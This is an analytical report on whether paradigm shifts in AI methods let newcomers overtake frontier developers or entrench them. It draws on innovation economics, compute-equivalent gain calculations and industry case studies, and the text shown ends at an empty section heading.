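# Whether Paradigm Shifts Reset AI Leadership or Entrench Incumbent Developers

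## What counts as a paradigm shift, an incumbent and a lead

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and at any given time they use much the same methods. Occasionally those methods change. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design that became the basis of modern language models. In 2024 OpenAI released models that work through a problem at length before answering, and its rivals soon had their own. Changes on this scale are called paradigm shifts, and people disagree about how they affect the ranking of the companies. Some think a new method makes old advantages worthless, so that every company starts again from roughly the same position. Others think whoever has the most computing power copies the method and runs it at larger scale, so that the leaders end up further ahead.

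The AI systems in this report are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. A computer sets their adjustable numbers, called parameters, by working through examples. A network's architecture determines which quantities it computes from which others, and in what order. A training method is the procedure for setting the parameters. Language models begin with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Later stages shape how they answer, or let them learn to solve problems by trial and error. Compute is the computing power these systems require. Researchers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Developers use it for experiments and for serving users, as well as for training the models they release.

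The case for a reset starts from the possibility that current methods will stop producing major advances. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI executive who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he expects the large developers' current approach to stall but still earn a great deal of money. He said his own company is distinguished by a different technical approach. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he also thinks that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference without transforming what they can do. If he is right, having ten times a rival's compute adds little important capability, and the advantage goes to whoever has the right idea. Large developers may also be slow to look for that idea, since a failed attempt costs more when the training run is many times larger.

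That last point comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, but the essay reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together. If both sides adopt the same new technique, that tenfold gap remains. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which has now been done. It argues that if progress stopped, the large developers would spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already have, and then carry on. This assumes that the next method will run well on the machines built for the current one, which is much of what the opposing side doubts.

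Neither camp claims that a new method stays private for ever. Sutskever himself expects that one company's success would show the rest that "something different is possible", and that they would then try to work out how. The camps disagree about how long the method stays private, and what a large data centre is worth once others have it.

### Where ordinary progress ends

A paradigm shift is a change of architecture or training method so large that developers can't stay competitive by scaling up the old method at ordinary cost. A developer can match a rival's twofold improvement by buying twice the compute, but can't match a hundredfold improvement that way. The range between these is wide, and whether a change within it counts as a paradigm shift is a matter of judgement. Some shifts are also more fundamental than others. Astral Codex Ten arranges the landmarks as a family tree, running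 from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning (about 2010) and the transformer to the reasoning methods of 2024. A successor to the transformer might still use deep learning and most of what developers know, but much less of that knowledge would apply to a successor to deep learning.

The best experimental evidence on the boundary makes it look even less clear. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design for processing text, across a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times the transformer's compute to reach a lenient error threshold and 29 times to reach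 a stricter one. They estimated the factor at about 77 for the compute budgets of 2017. For 2023 budgets they extrapolated a factor of 352, even for transformers scaled by the less efficient rule that developers followed early on.

So the transformer was a modest improvement or a paradigm shift depending on how much compute the developer had. A developer with little compute could have kept the LSTM and made up the difference by using more. The direction of this result is easier to trust than the large figures, because the biggest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 number is a long extrapolation, sensitive to small changes in the fitted slope. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth, with rare architectural transitions between long stretches of refinement.

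Not every large gain involves a recognisable invention, either. The same researchers attribute a factor of 3.7 to a change in how developers split compute between model size and the amount of training text, which required no new architecture. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

Dating a shift from benchmark results is no simpler. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) call the arrival of reasoning models a paradigm shift, and they find that the best models' capability rose almost twice as fast after the spring of 2024 as before. But this acceleration began some months before reasoning models took off. Their detection method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

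### Compute-equivalent gain

The factors of 8, 29 and 352 are all compute-equivalent gains. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to quantify the benefit of techniques that developers add after the main training. They looked for a smaller model with the technique that beat a larger model without it, and compared the training compute of the two. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 10, the new method needs a tenth of the compute to match the old one.

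Why f should depend on C at all takes a line of algebra. Suppose that each method's error, leaving aside the part that no model can remove, falls as a power of compute: a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new. Setting the new method's error at C/f equal to the old method's error at C and solving gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

When the exponents are equal, C cancels out and every developer gets the same multiple. The improvement is scale-dependent when the new method has the steeper exponent, because the gain then grows with the budget.

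Suppose two developers have 10 and 100 units of compute, and f(C) is the square root of C. This is the case where a = b and β is twice α, which exaggerates the effect to give round numbers. With the new method, the first developer matches an old-method budget of 100, because 100/√100 is 10, and the second matches an old-method budget of 10,000. The second developer's advantage is still tenfold in new-method compute, but it has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold in old-method compute. This growth isn't only a result of the unit used, because the ratio between the two developers' errors also rises, from 10^α to 10^β.

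The choice of baseline can determine how much progress is measured. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern transformers improves by about 63% a year when they measure it against the LSTM, but not at all when they measure it against a plain transformer.

A scale-dependent method may also be hard to spot. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) allows for advances that have no effect, or even worsen results, at ordinary levels of compute and help only with more. A developer with a small cluster could try the next paradigm, see no benefit and drop it.

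### Three ways to measure a lead

In this report, a lead mainly means how long ago the leader reached its rival's current level of capability. A capability gap is the difference between the two developers on some scale at one moment. A third measure, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which the follower would have to multiply its compute to match the leader without changing its own method.

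Capability gaps between models are usually measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The further a model's capability is above a benchmark's difficulty, the better it does on that benchmark. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. The index reduces many skills to one number, developers can train models towards the tests, and a model without enough benchmark results gets no score.

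The index can measure the same gap in months or in points. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or by 8 points. The gap in months depends on what counts as catching up. It is four months if a downloadable model only has to be not significantly worse than an earlier leader, and six if it has to score strictly higher.

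A lead can grow in points while shrinking in months. Suppose a leader has 110 points and a follower has 100, and both gain 10 points a year. After a new method arrives, both gain 40 points a year from shared advances, and the leader gains another 4 a year from its own work. Suppose also that ten times the compute adds 10 points under the old method and 20 under the new one.

| | At the start | One year later |
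|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 110 | 154 |
| Follower's score | 100 | 140 |
| Capability gap | 10 points | 14 points |
| Lead in time | 12 months | just under 4 months |
| Extra compute to close the gap, old method | 10 times | 25 times |
| Extra compute to close the gap, new method | – | 5 times |

The follower has fallen further behind in points, but its lag in time has shrunk by eight months. In compute, it has either fallen further behind or caught up, depending on the counting method.

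The reasoning behind the example comes from *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a post correcting the writer's own mistake about whether one AI project could come to dominate the world. Two identical cars accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the front car stays three seconds ahead. If most of the front car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows a little, but the interval in seconds shrinks dramatically. A reader asked whether power over rivals might depend on the distance after all, and the writer conceded that it might.

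A shorter lead in months is weak evidence that a paradigm shift has reset AI leadership. Any shift that speeds up all developers will shorten leads measured in months, even if no follower narrows its capability gap with the leader.

### What decides the outcome

Four factors determine how a shift affects a lead: who discovers the method, how long rivals take to copy it (the copying lag), how much of the old stock of assets stays useful, and how much each developer gains at its own scale. Suppose an incumbent, meaning a developer at or near the frontier when the shift begins, has 100 units of compute and a challenger has 10. The challenger discovers a method that makes compute 20 times as effective at every scale. It can now do what would have taken 200 units under the old method, so it leads until the incumbent copies the method and reaches the equivalent of 2,000. With a gain of 5, the challenger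 would have reached only 50 and never led. If the gain were 20 but only a tenth of the incumbent's compute were useful under the new method, both would end up at 200. If all of that compute stayed useful and the gain grew with scale, the incumbent would regain a larger proportional lead than it had before the shift.

None of the four is independent of compute. On discovery, Epoch AI's essay on compute-poor developers points out that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, and that developers spend most of their compute on experiments. Lin Junyang, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing meeting in January 2026 that American compute may exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He said much of that compute goes into next-generation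 research, whereas his own team uses most of its compute just to meet delivery requirements. He also thought that scarcity forces a kind of engineering that richer developers have little reason to attempt.

At the same meeting, Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, was confident that Chinese developers can work out a method within months once somebody has shown that it works. He saw their ability to lead a new paradigm as the open question. Copying also has a minimum delay because, as Epoch AI notes, even a rival that understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months.

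Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) lists massive compute, access to data and tolerance for long losses as requirements for start-ups to compete at the frontier. Of the assets involved, money stays useful after any change of method, but data and specialised hardware might not.

The gain can differ greatly with the amount of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the inventions of roughly the decade to 2023 gave a gain of about 20-fold to someone training with 10^16 FLOP, and about 3,360-fold at around 10^22 FLOP, the scale of 2023's notable models.

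"Reset" can mean a change of order among developers already at the frontier or the entry of a new one, and the arithmetic differs for each. To pass a rival, a developer needs a gain larger than the ratio of the rival's compute budget to its own. Among near-equals that ratio is close to one, so almost any real improvement can change the order until the others copy it. A newcomer with a tenth of the compute needs a gain of more than ten, and must then keep its position after others have copied the improvement. The argument that compute wins is therefore much stronger against entry than against a reshuffle, and it is little help in predicting which of several equally rich developers will lead.

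FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six neolabs will first have a frontier model. Neolabs are research-first start-ups that famous scientists founded to find new methods. The median date is April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence and June 2039 for Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. The ranges are very wide. Safe Superintelligence's runs from November 2027 to July 2039. A company that releases its models reaches the frontier when it ranks in the top five of a recognised index. This measure is again a problem, because LeCun thinks that human-level AI won't come from language models, and FutureSearch concedes that his lab's work would barely register on a text leaderboard. A newcomer with a truly different method could make a lot of progress before it showed up on the usual measures.

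## Which of a developer's assets survive a new technology

A frontier developer owns data centres, software, trained models and customer relationships, and employs people who know how to make the current method work. A new method can make some of these assets worthless and leave others as useful as before. Management researchers have studied this problem in older industries since the 1980s. Early studies examined whether established firms' technical skills still applied after a change of technology. Later studies found that many firms did well even when their skills became obsolete, because they owned something else that the new technology needed.

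### Skills that a change destroys or builds on

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson introduced the main distinction, between competence-destroying and competence-enhancing changes. A competence-destroying change requires new skills to develop and produce a product, so what established firms know becomes obsolete. A competence-enhancing change builds on what they know. Utterback's *Radical Innovation* (1993) gives examples of both. Quartz watches made the skills of mechanical watchmakers irrelevant, but the turbofan engine drew on what engine makers had already learned about jets.

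Tushman and Anderson studied airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers, looking for improvements in performance for the price that were too sharp for firms to match by scaling up or refining the older technology. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, put the total at eight in a combined 165 years of industry history. According to AcaWiki's summary of the 1986 paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, the results supported the prediction that competence-destroying changes bring in new firms and competence-enhancing ones strengthen the existing leaders. But the airlines had no competence-destroying change, so the evidence about such changes came from only two industries.

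Utterback later pooled the cement and minicomputer cases with those from other studies, for a total of 46 discontinuities. Newcomers introduced 23 of the 29 competence-destroying ones, and established firms introduced four, all of them changes to the way firms made cement or glass. Of the 17 competence-enhancing ones, established firms introduced ten and newcomers four. He couldn't assign the rest. The newcomers were new to the industry but not always small. General Motors, for example, counts as a newcomer in diesel locomotives.

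Besides skills, two other factors mattered in this sample. Newcomers introduced 15 of the 18 innovations that enlarged a market, but only 12 of the 28 that simply replaced an existing product or process. They also did better with products that firms assemble from parts, such as televisions, than with uniform materials such as glass. When all three factors favoured newcomers, they introduced every innovation whose origin was clear, and when none did, established firms introduced them all. Utterback drew this pattern from the same cases he used to test it, and he doubted that a larger, more representative sample would divide so neatly.

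The developer that introduces a technology also does not necessarily set its eventual standard. In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), Anderson and Tushman traced cement and glass from the late nineteenth century to 1980, and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. They found that a breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", in which many versions compete until one usually becomes the standard, or "dominant design", unless patents prevent this. The dominant design was never the original breakthrough, and it performed worse than the best versions available at the time.

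The study notes *P. Anderson and M. Tushman* include the hypothesis that newcomers would set the standard, or dominant design, after a breakthrough that made existing skills obsolete (competence-destroying), and that established firms would set it after one that built on those skills (competence-enhancing). The transformer fits a related claim, that the original version of a breakthrough does not become the standard. Google's 2017 version had one half to process a sentence and another to generate its translation, and most of today's language models use only the second half. It is less certain whether dominant designs cause the later pattern of innovation. Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the studies and concluded that researchers must first resolve conceptual and empirical problems.

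### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

A firm can lose its lead even when most of its technical knowledge is still correct. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they work together. In their example, central air conditioning would be a radical innovation for a maker of large ceiling fans, because it needs different components and a different design. A portable fan would be an architectural innovation, because it still has a motor, a blade and a control system, but they interact differently. The motor now sits in the room next to the blade, and its size and weight affect the rest of the design in new ways.

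Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They gathered costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic optical technology hardly changed, but the arrangement of the components changed four times, and each time a new entrant took the lead. Canon made 67% of sales in the first of these four generations, Perkin-Elmer 78% in the second, GCA 55% in the third and Nikon 70% in the fourth. These shares are cumulative, and the newest machines had only just entered the market.

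Kasper Instruments shows how a capable firm could miss such a change. In 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against the wafer while light shines through. Contact can damage the mask, so the next generation, proximity aligners, held it slightly away from the wafer. Kasper already had a mechanism that separated the mask and wafer during alignment, and it offered a slightly modified version in a new machine. But the gap now had to stay precise during exposure too, which depended on how the mechanism interacted with the rest of the machine.

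When customers complained that its proximity aligner was inaccurate, Kasper blamed their processing, which had usually been the cause with contact aligners. Its engineers then examined Canon's proximity aligner and called it a copy of their own. They had judged it by the criteria they used for contact machines, so they considered the redesigned gap mechanism unimportant. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA later dismissed Nikon's machine as a copy too. GCA had organised its departments by component, so few of its engineers were responsible for understanding how the components interacted.

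In nearly every case the leading firm had invested heavily in the next generation, so a lack of money or effort can't be the main explanation. Kasper also struggled with high-volume manufacturing and frequent changes of top management, among other problems. But the same thing happened in four successive generations, so bad luck at one company is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The transformer was partly an architectural innovation in this sense. Its designers built the whole network around attention, a technique that already helped older networks to pick out relevant words. A researcher's understanding of attention from 2016 was still useful in 2018, but experience of fitting it into the older networks was much less useful. Kasper's mistake is harder for AI developers to make, because developers can run a rival's released model on shared benchmarks within hours. That protection is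 weaker if the benchmarks measure what the old method was good at.

### What the new technology still needs

Inventing a product is often not enough to profit from it. EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE's medical division, which already had a reputation among hospitals for quality and service. That reputation is an example of a complementary asset, which is anything besides the invention that a firm needs to make money from it. Rothaermel and Hill divide complementary assets into generic ones, which anyone can buy or hire on ordinary terms, and specialised ones, which take years to build and are hard to imitate. They predicted that even a competence-destroying change would help established firms if selling the new product required specialised assets they already had.

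They tested this on four industries from 1972 to 1997, looking for a lasting change in the profitability of the established firms.

| Industry | New technology | Assets needed to sell it | Year of change | Established firms' profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Personal computer | Generic | 1983 | Fell |
| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Generic | 1981 | Fell |
| Pharmaceuticals | Biotechnology | Specialised | 1985 or 1986 | Rose |
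| Telecommunications | Mobile telephony | Specialised | 1985 or 1988 | Rose |

(The two rows with alternative years depend on whether profit is compared with equity or with total assets.)

Established drug companies are the clearest case of firms that lost their technical advantage and did well anyway. By one estimate, a scientist moving from traditional chemical screening to genetic engineering lost the use of more than 80% of their relevant skills. But a biotechnology start-up still had to take its drug through clinical trials and sell it to doctors, and the established companies knew how to do both. Genentech developed the first genetically engineered insulin, and Eli Lilly ran the trials and distributed it. Established companies were eventually marketing seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs. They had developed none of the seven but kept about half of the revenue.

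Drug companies formed an average of 78 alliances a year after the change, while computer companies formed only five. Personal computer makers didn't need the old firms' sales forces, because they sold cheaper machines to different customers through shops and resellers. New steelmakers could also use independent resellers.

Rothaermel and Hill also compared firms within each group. Cash helped an established firm more when the necessary assets were generic, presumably because the firm could buy a newcomer outright. The firm's own research spending helped more when the assets were specialised, since a firm that understands the new science makes a better partner. The research result held for both measures of profit, but the cash result held fully only for return on equity.

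The sample has just two industries of each kind, and other events may explain part of the result. The American government broke up AT&T in 1984, shortly before telecommunications profits rose. Drug companies were also improving their traditional chemical drugs, and the study couldn't separate those gains from those due to biotechnology. However, Rothaermel and Hill cite supporting evidence from Mary Tripsas's 1997 study of typesetting, which found that specialised complementary assets can protect established firms from technological change.

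In 2013, Anna Bergek and colleagues argued from evidence in the car and gas turbine industries that earlier researchers had exaggerated newcomers' power to displace established firms. They used the term "creative accumulation" for the way successful incumbents keep improving the existing technology quickly, acquire the new one, and combine the two into a better product. Reasoning models fit this description well, because developers made them by applying reinforcement learning to language models they already had.

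An incumbent can keep up with a new technology only if it can acquire the new skills required. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* tests this condition with two changes in the market for cancer drugs. Both replaced chemotherapy with drugs aimed at specific targets, and both made old skills obsolete to the same degree. One used small molecules, and established firms could obtain every new capability it required, so their research kept pace with the newcomers'. The other used large molecules and required one capability that established firms and many newcomers couldn't get. In that case, established firms fell behind only the newcomers that had this capability.

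This comparison is especially useful for AI because it holds the market and the loss of old skills constant. It implies that an incumbent loses little when its expertise becomes obsolete if it can hire people who understand the new method or work the method out from published results. A neolab would do best with a method that outsiders can't learn, even if that method made less of the incumbents' knowledge obsolete.

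### AI developers' assets across three shifts

The next table applies these ideas to the transformer, the scaling of language models, and reasoning models. Each rating compares how useful an existing asset was before and after the shift. The last column matters because an asset protects an incumbent only if newcomers can't easily get the same asset.

*Analysis: the ratings are judgements, not measurements.*

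| Asset | Transformer (2017) | Scaling (about 2020) | Reasoning models (2024) | Can a newcomer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Raised | Raised | Raised | By renting, if capacity is available |
| Training software | Lowered | Raised | Kept | Partly, since much of it is free |
| Data | Kept | Raised | Kept | Public text, but not users' data |
| Staff: model designers and task specialists | Lowered | Lowered | Kept | By hiring |
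| Staff: engineers of large training runs | Kept | Raised | Kept | By hiring, but few people have the experience |
| Trained base models | Lowered | Lowered | Raised | Slightly weaker ones are free |
| Customers | Kept | Kept | Kept | Only by winning them over |
| Capital | Kept | Raised | Kept | From investors |

The transformer column shows why it makes little sense to call a shift competence-destroying for a whole company. Google had built its translation system from LSTMs, which work through a text one word at a time. The transformer devalued some of its specialists' experience with LSTMs, along with the existing models and specialised code. But the transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so it made Google's data centres more valuable.

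Scaling devalued the skills of a different group, the many researchers who had spent years building separate systems for translation, summarising or answering questions, because a single large model could now attempt all of these. Collections of hand-labelled examples for one task also lost value, although the table lists data as having gained value because large amounts of general text became much more useful. Engineers who could keep thousands of chips working on one model became more valuable.

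Trained base models lost more of their value than other assets in the first two shifts, but kept it in the third. A developer can't load an LSTM's parameters into a transformer, and a small language model soon looks weak beside a much larger one. Reasoning models, the third shift, start from an existing base model, so a strong one became more valuable in 2024. Incumbents benefited less than they might have, because newcomers can download models only a few months behind the best.

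None of the three shifts made chips and data centres less useful. This supports the view that incumbents keep their main advantage, but it also means that recent history doesn't show what would happen in the case that would hurt them most, a new method that benefits little from large clusters. Steel went through a change of this kind when the electric arc furnace cut both the smallest efficient plant size and the capital cost per ton of capacity by a factor of ten. Plants that used it went from nothing to half of American steel sales in thirty years, and many of the older producers went bankrupt. The transformer had the opposite effect, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

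In Rothaermel and Hill's terms, compute is a generic asset as long as a start-up can rent as much as it needs at the market price. It becomes more like a specialised asset when the start-up needs a very large cluster and only a few companies have one. A neolab with a promising method would then be in Genentech's position, and the cluster's owner could demand a share of the proceeds. Such a deal might make the neolab rich but leave it dependent on the incumbents.

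### How far the comparison holds

Researchers in this field usually classify a change after they know how it turned out. Tushman and Anderson wrote that discontinuities "are only known in retrospect". Rothaermel and Hill accept that nobody can say which assets an undiscovered technology will need, but they think biotechnology's effects were predictable in 1973, when scientists published the basic technique, because drug companies would obviously still have to run trials and sell drugs. Yet many biotechnology start-ups tried to do everything themselves and failed, and the pattern took at least a decade to become clear. The AI table also relies on hindsight, since few people in 2017 would have guessed how much the transformer would add to the value of a large data centre.

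The categories are also loosely defined. Ehrnberg (1995), in *On the Definition and Measurement of Technological Discontinuities*, complained that researchers disagree about what changes discontinuously, and that most who study changes in competence don't explain how they measured the size of the technical change. Even in the computer case, Rothaermel and Hill concede that the real discontinuity may have been Intel's 1971 microprocessor, which came ten years before the IBM personal computer. IBM is also hard to categorize, because its own machine set the standard that shifted power in the industry towards Compaq, Intel and Microsoft.

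Profit is a poor guide to which company leads technically. Rothaermel and Hill measured returns to shareholders' equity and to total assets, and by those measures the drug companies did very well, even though start-ups had made the discoveries. An AI incumbent could keep its customers and earn more than ever while another developer built the most capable systems. The evidence on complementary assets is therefore more useful for predicting which companies will survive a shift than which will lead technically after it.

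Older industries also changed much more slowly than AI has. Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel, whose work Utterback describes, found that a new technology took between five and fourteen years to overtake the old one in sales. Nucor opened its first steel plant with an electric arc furnace in 1969, and established steelmakers' profits began to fall only in 1981. A newcomer with that much time can build factories and find customers before incumbents respond effectively. AI developers have been copying one another within months, which leaves a newcomer little time to acquire the assets it lacks. Such fast copying also gives an incumbent that misreads a new method, as Kasper did, a chance to see the results and correct its mistake before losing many customers.

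## Why incumbents and newcomers bet differently on new methods

Kasper and GCA lost their markets partly because they misread a rival's design. But a firm can also understand a new method and still spend little on it, because the method would replace a product that already makes money, while a newcomer has no such product to lose. Economists have argued since the 1960s about how much this difference matters and whether an incumbent's fear of being overtaken cancels it out.

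### The replacement effect and the fear of losing a monopoly

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to a firm in a competitive industry. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) reviews his argument and the theory that followed. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and an invention would earn its sole owner 120. The monopolist gains only 20, because the 120 replaces the 100 it already earns. A newcomer with no existing profits gains the whole 120, so it has reason to spend up to six times as much on the research. The economist Jean Tirole called this the replacement effect.

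Arrow distinguished drastic inventions from minor ones. An invention is drastic if the old technology can't compete even when the inventor charges a monopoly price. After a minor invention, the old technology still limits what the inventor can charge, so two firms can end up sharing the market.

Arrow's monopolist didn't have to worry about anyone else making the invention. In Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 model, however, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whichever spends more on research is certain to get it, as in an auction. Suppose that the monopolist earns 100 now, that the invention is minor, and that the two firms would earn 40 each if they competed. Winning the patent then saves the monopolist 60, even if it never uses the invention. The newcomer can't sensibly bid more than 40, so the monopolist wins. It can afford to bid more because one firm alone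 earns 100, while two competing firms earn only 80 between them. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* describes their thesis as covering even a monopolist that outspends rivals who are more efficient at research.

Under this argument, the monopolist has no advantage when the invention is drastic. The winner then earns 120 and the loser nothing, so each firm would bid up to 120.

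### What uncertainty changes

Research spending makes success more likely, but nobody knows when it will come. Jennifer Reinganum modeled this in her 1983 paper *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*. A firm's spending sets its success rate, h, and the probability that it makes the discovery before time t is 1 − e^(−ht). The incumbent keeps earning its 100 until somebody succeeds, so by spending more it brings forward the end of its own profits. In the auction it had no such reason to hold back, because the invention was coming whatever it did. Reinganum concluded that for drastic inventions, and for some minor ones, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and so gets the patent less than half the time.

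A simpler calculation, without the timing, shows how the two results are connected. Let q be the chance that the newcomer will make the invention if the incumbent doesn't. A drastic invention is worth 20 to the incumbent if the newcomer would have failed and 120 if the newcomer would have succeeded, so its average value is 20(1 − q) + 120q, or 20 + 100q. If a minor invention adds nothing to the incumbent's monopoly profit, it is worth 60q to the incumbent, because its only use is to keep the newcomer out. The newcomer gains 120 from a drastic invention or 40 from a minor one, regardless of q.

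| Value of making the invention | Newcomer would fail (q = 0) | Even chance (q = ½) | Newcomer would succeed (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic, to the incumbent | 20 | 70 | 120 |
| Drastic, to the newcomer | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Minor, to the incumbent | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Minor, to the newcomer | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first column of figures shows Arrow's case, and the last shows Gilbert and Newbery's. The incumbent never values a drastic invention more than the newcomer does, but it values a minor one more if it thinks the newcomer has a better than two-thirds chance of success. This fits Gilbert's results for the full model with uncertain timing, where he easily found minor inventions that led the incumbent to invest at more than twice the newcomer's rate.

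Reinganum later extended her model to many challengers and a series of drastic inventions, each more valuable than the last. Whoever makes one discovery becomes the incumbent in the race for the next and invests less than any single challenger. With two challengers, the incumbent's chance of making the next discovery is therefore below a third. If paradigm shifts in AI worked like this, leadership would change hands often.

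These results may not apply to AI, because they depend on assumptions that fit it badly. No firm has a monopoly at the AI frontier. Gilbert cites work by John Vickers showing that when several firms already compete, a newcomer may value a small cost reduction more than any of them does. Jan Boone found that a new process is worth most to the most efficient firm when competition is fierce, and to the least efficient firm when competition is weak. New products also differ from cheaper processes because a firm can sell both the old and new versions to different customers, as AI developers do. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that this can reverse Arrow's ranking when the new product is better.

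Exclusive ownership is the assumption that fits worst. If either firm in the example could immediately copy the other's drastic invention, and each then earned 40, the newcomer's reward for inventing would fall from 120 to 40. The incumbent's profit would fall from 100 to 40 if it invented, so it would rather nobody did. Fast copying gives both firms less reason to look for something new, although a big firm can still profit from applying an invention to its own large output.

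### Customers who don't want the new product

Clayton Christensen gave a different explanation for why good firms miss new technologies, based on his study of companies that made disk drives, the components that store a computer's data. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) reports that established firms usually led when an innovation improved something their existing customers cared about, such as capacity. Christensen called these innovations sustaining. New firms led when an innovation made drives smaller and lighter but worse by the usual measures, which he called disruptive. Established firms' best customers had no use for such drives, and the profits looked poor. The new firms sold to other buyers at first, then improved the drives until mainstream customers wanted them too.

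Christensen argued that established firms had often led even in technological changes that made their skills obsolete, as long as their customers wanted the result. He and his colleagues later added that an innovation can be disruptive for one firm and sustaining for another. For example, the internet let catalogue retailers sell more in the way they already did, but it hurt shops. Some incumbents survived by setting up separate units that were free to pursue the new business.

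Such additions make the theory more realistic but harder to test. Danneels, in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), complained that Christensen gave no clear criteria for calling a technology disruptive. Christensen's case studies covered only technologies that succeeded, though others, such as the Iridium satellite phone, looked promising and failed. Incumbents that ignored those were right. Some successful technologies also don't fit the pattern, since DVDs had better pictures than videocassettes from the start. Danneels suggested that some firms may have made lucky choices that people then explained in hindsight, and he called for tests on cases whose outcome nobody yet knew.

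Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) later tested the economic theories more carefully in the industry Christensen had studied. It used data on disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998, when desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. As his 2013 draft explains, Igami first estimated how readily buyers replaced old drives with new ones and what each kind cost to make. He then worked out which innovation costs would best explain when firms entered, switched to the new drives or quit. Finally, he simulated the industry again with firms ignoring one motive at a time.

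Over four changes in hard drive size, only about half of established firms moved to the next generation, about two years after the newcomers. Yet in the transition that Igami modelled, innovating cost established firms substantially less than it cost newcomers, and they had strong reasons to move before their rivals. Cannibalisation, the loss of sales of their old drives, explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between the two groups. Much of what looked like bureaucratic slowness may have been a reasonable reluctance to compete with their own products.

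This is the best available measurement of the replacement effect, but it concerns the adoption of a known technology. The industry broadly agreed on what the next drives would be, so firms only had to decide when to make them. Firms looking for the next AI method, by contrast, don't know what it is.

### Whether frontier developers hold back

The replacement effect weakens a frontier developer's incentive to pursue a new method that would replace revenue from its current models. But that revenue wouldn't last if the developer stopped improving them, because rivals would overtake it within months. When several rich developers are pursuing the same improvement, a rival will almost certainly make it if the developer doesn't, so the replacement effect nearly disappears. The effect is strongest for ideas that the developer doubts anyone can make work, or that only a small outsider is trying. If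 the theory is right, incumbents will neglect unfashionable ideas more than expensive ones.

Incumbents are also cautious because they have more to lose if a new method fails. A developer that puts its largest training run into an unproven method may lose both the money and the months in which it could have trained a better model with established methods. Its customers can go elsewhere in that time, whereas a start-up without customers loses only the money.

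However, large developers can test an idea in many small trials without betting their main training run on it. Epoch AI's finding that developers spend most of their compute on experiments suggests that they do. Incumbents have also introduced new paradigms. OpenAI already had ChatGPT when it released the first reasoning models in 2024. Disruption theory would predict this, since paying users wanted better answers. Google's slowness to release a chatbot fits the replacement effect better, because Google had a search business to protect.

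Researchers inside the same company compete for compute, and small trials don't settle which ideas get large amounts of it. *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When Valuation Becomes a Recruiting Tool", 2026), published in Chinese by Sina Tech (新浪科技), carries a report by Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm. Leonis argues that researchers leave when their employer won't give them as much compute as they think an idea deserves. Outside investors then fund the work directly. If Leonis is right, neolabs are partly pursuing ideas that incumbents declined to back on the scale their supporters wanted.

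### The neolabs' bets

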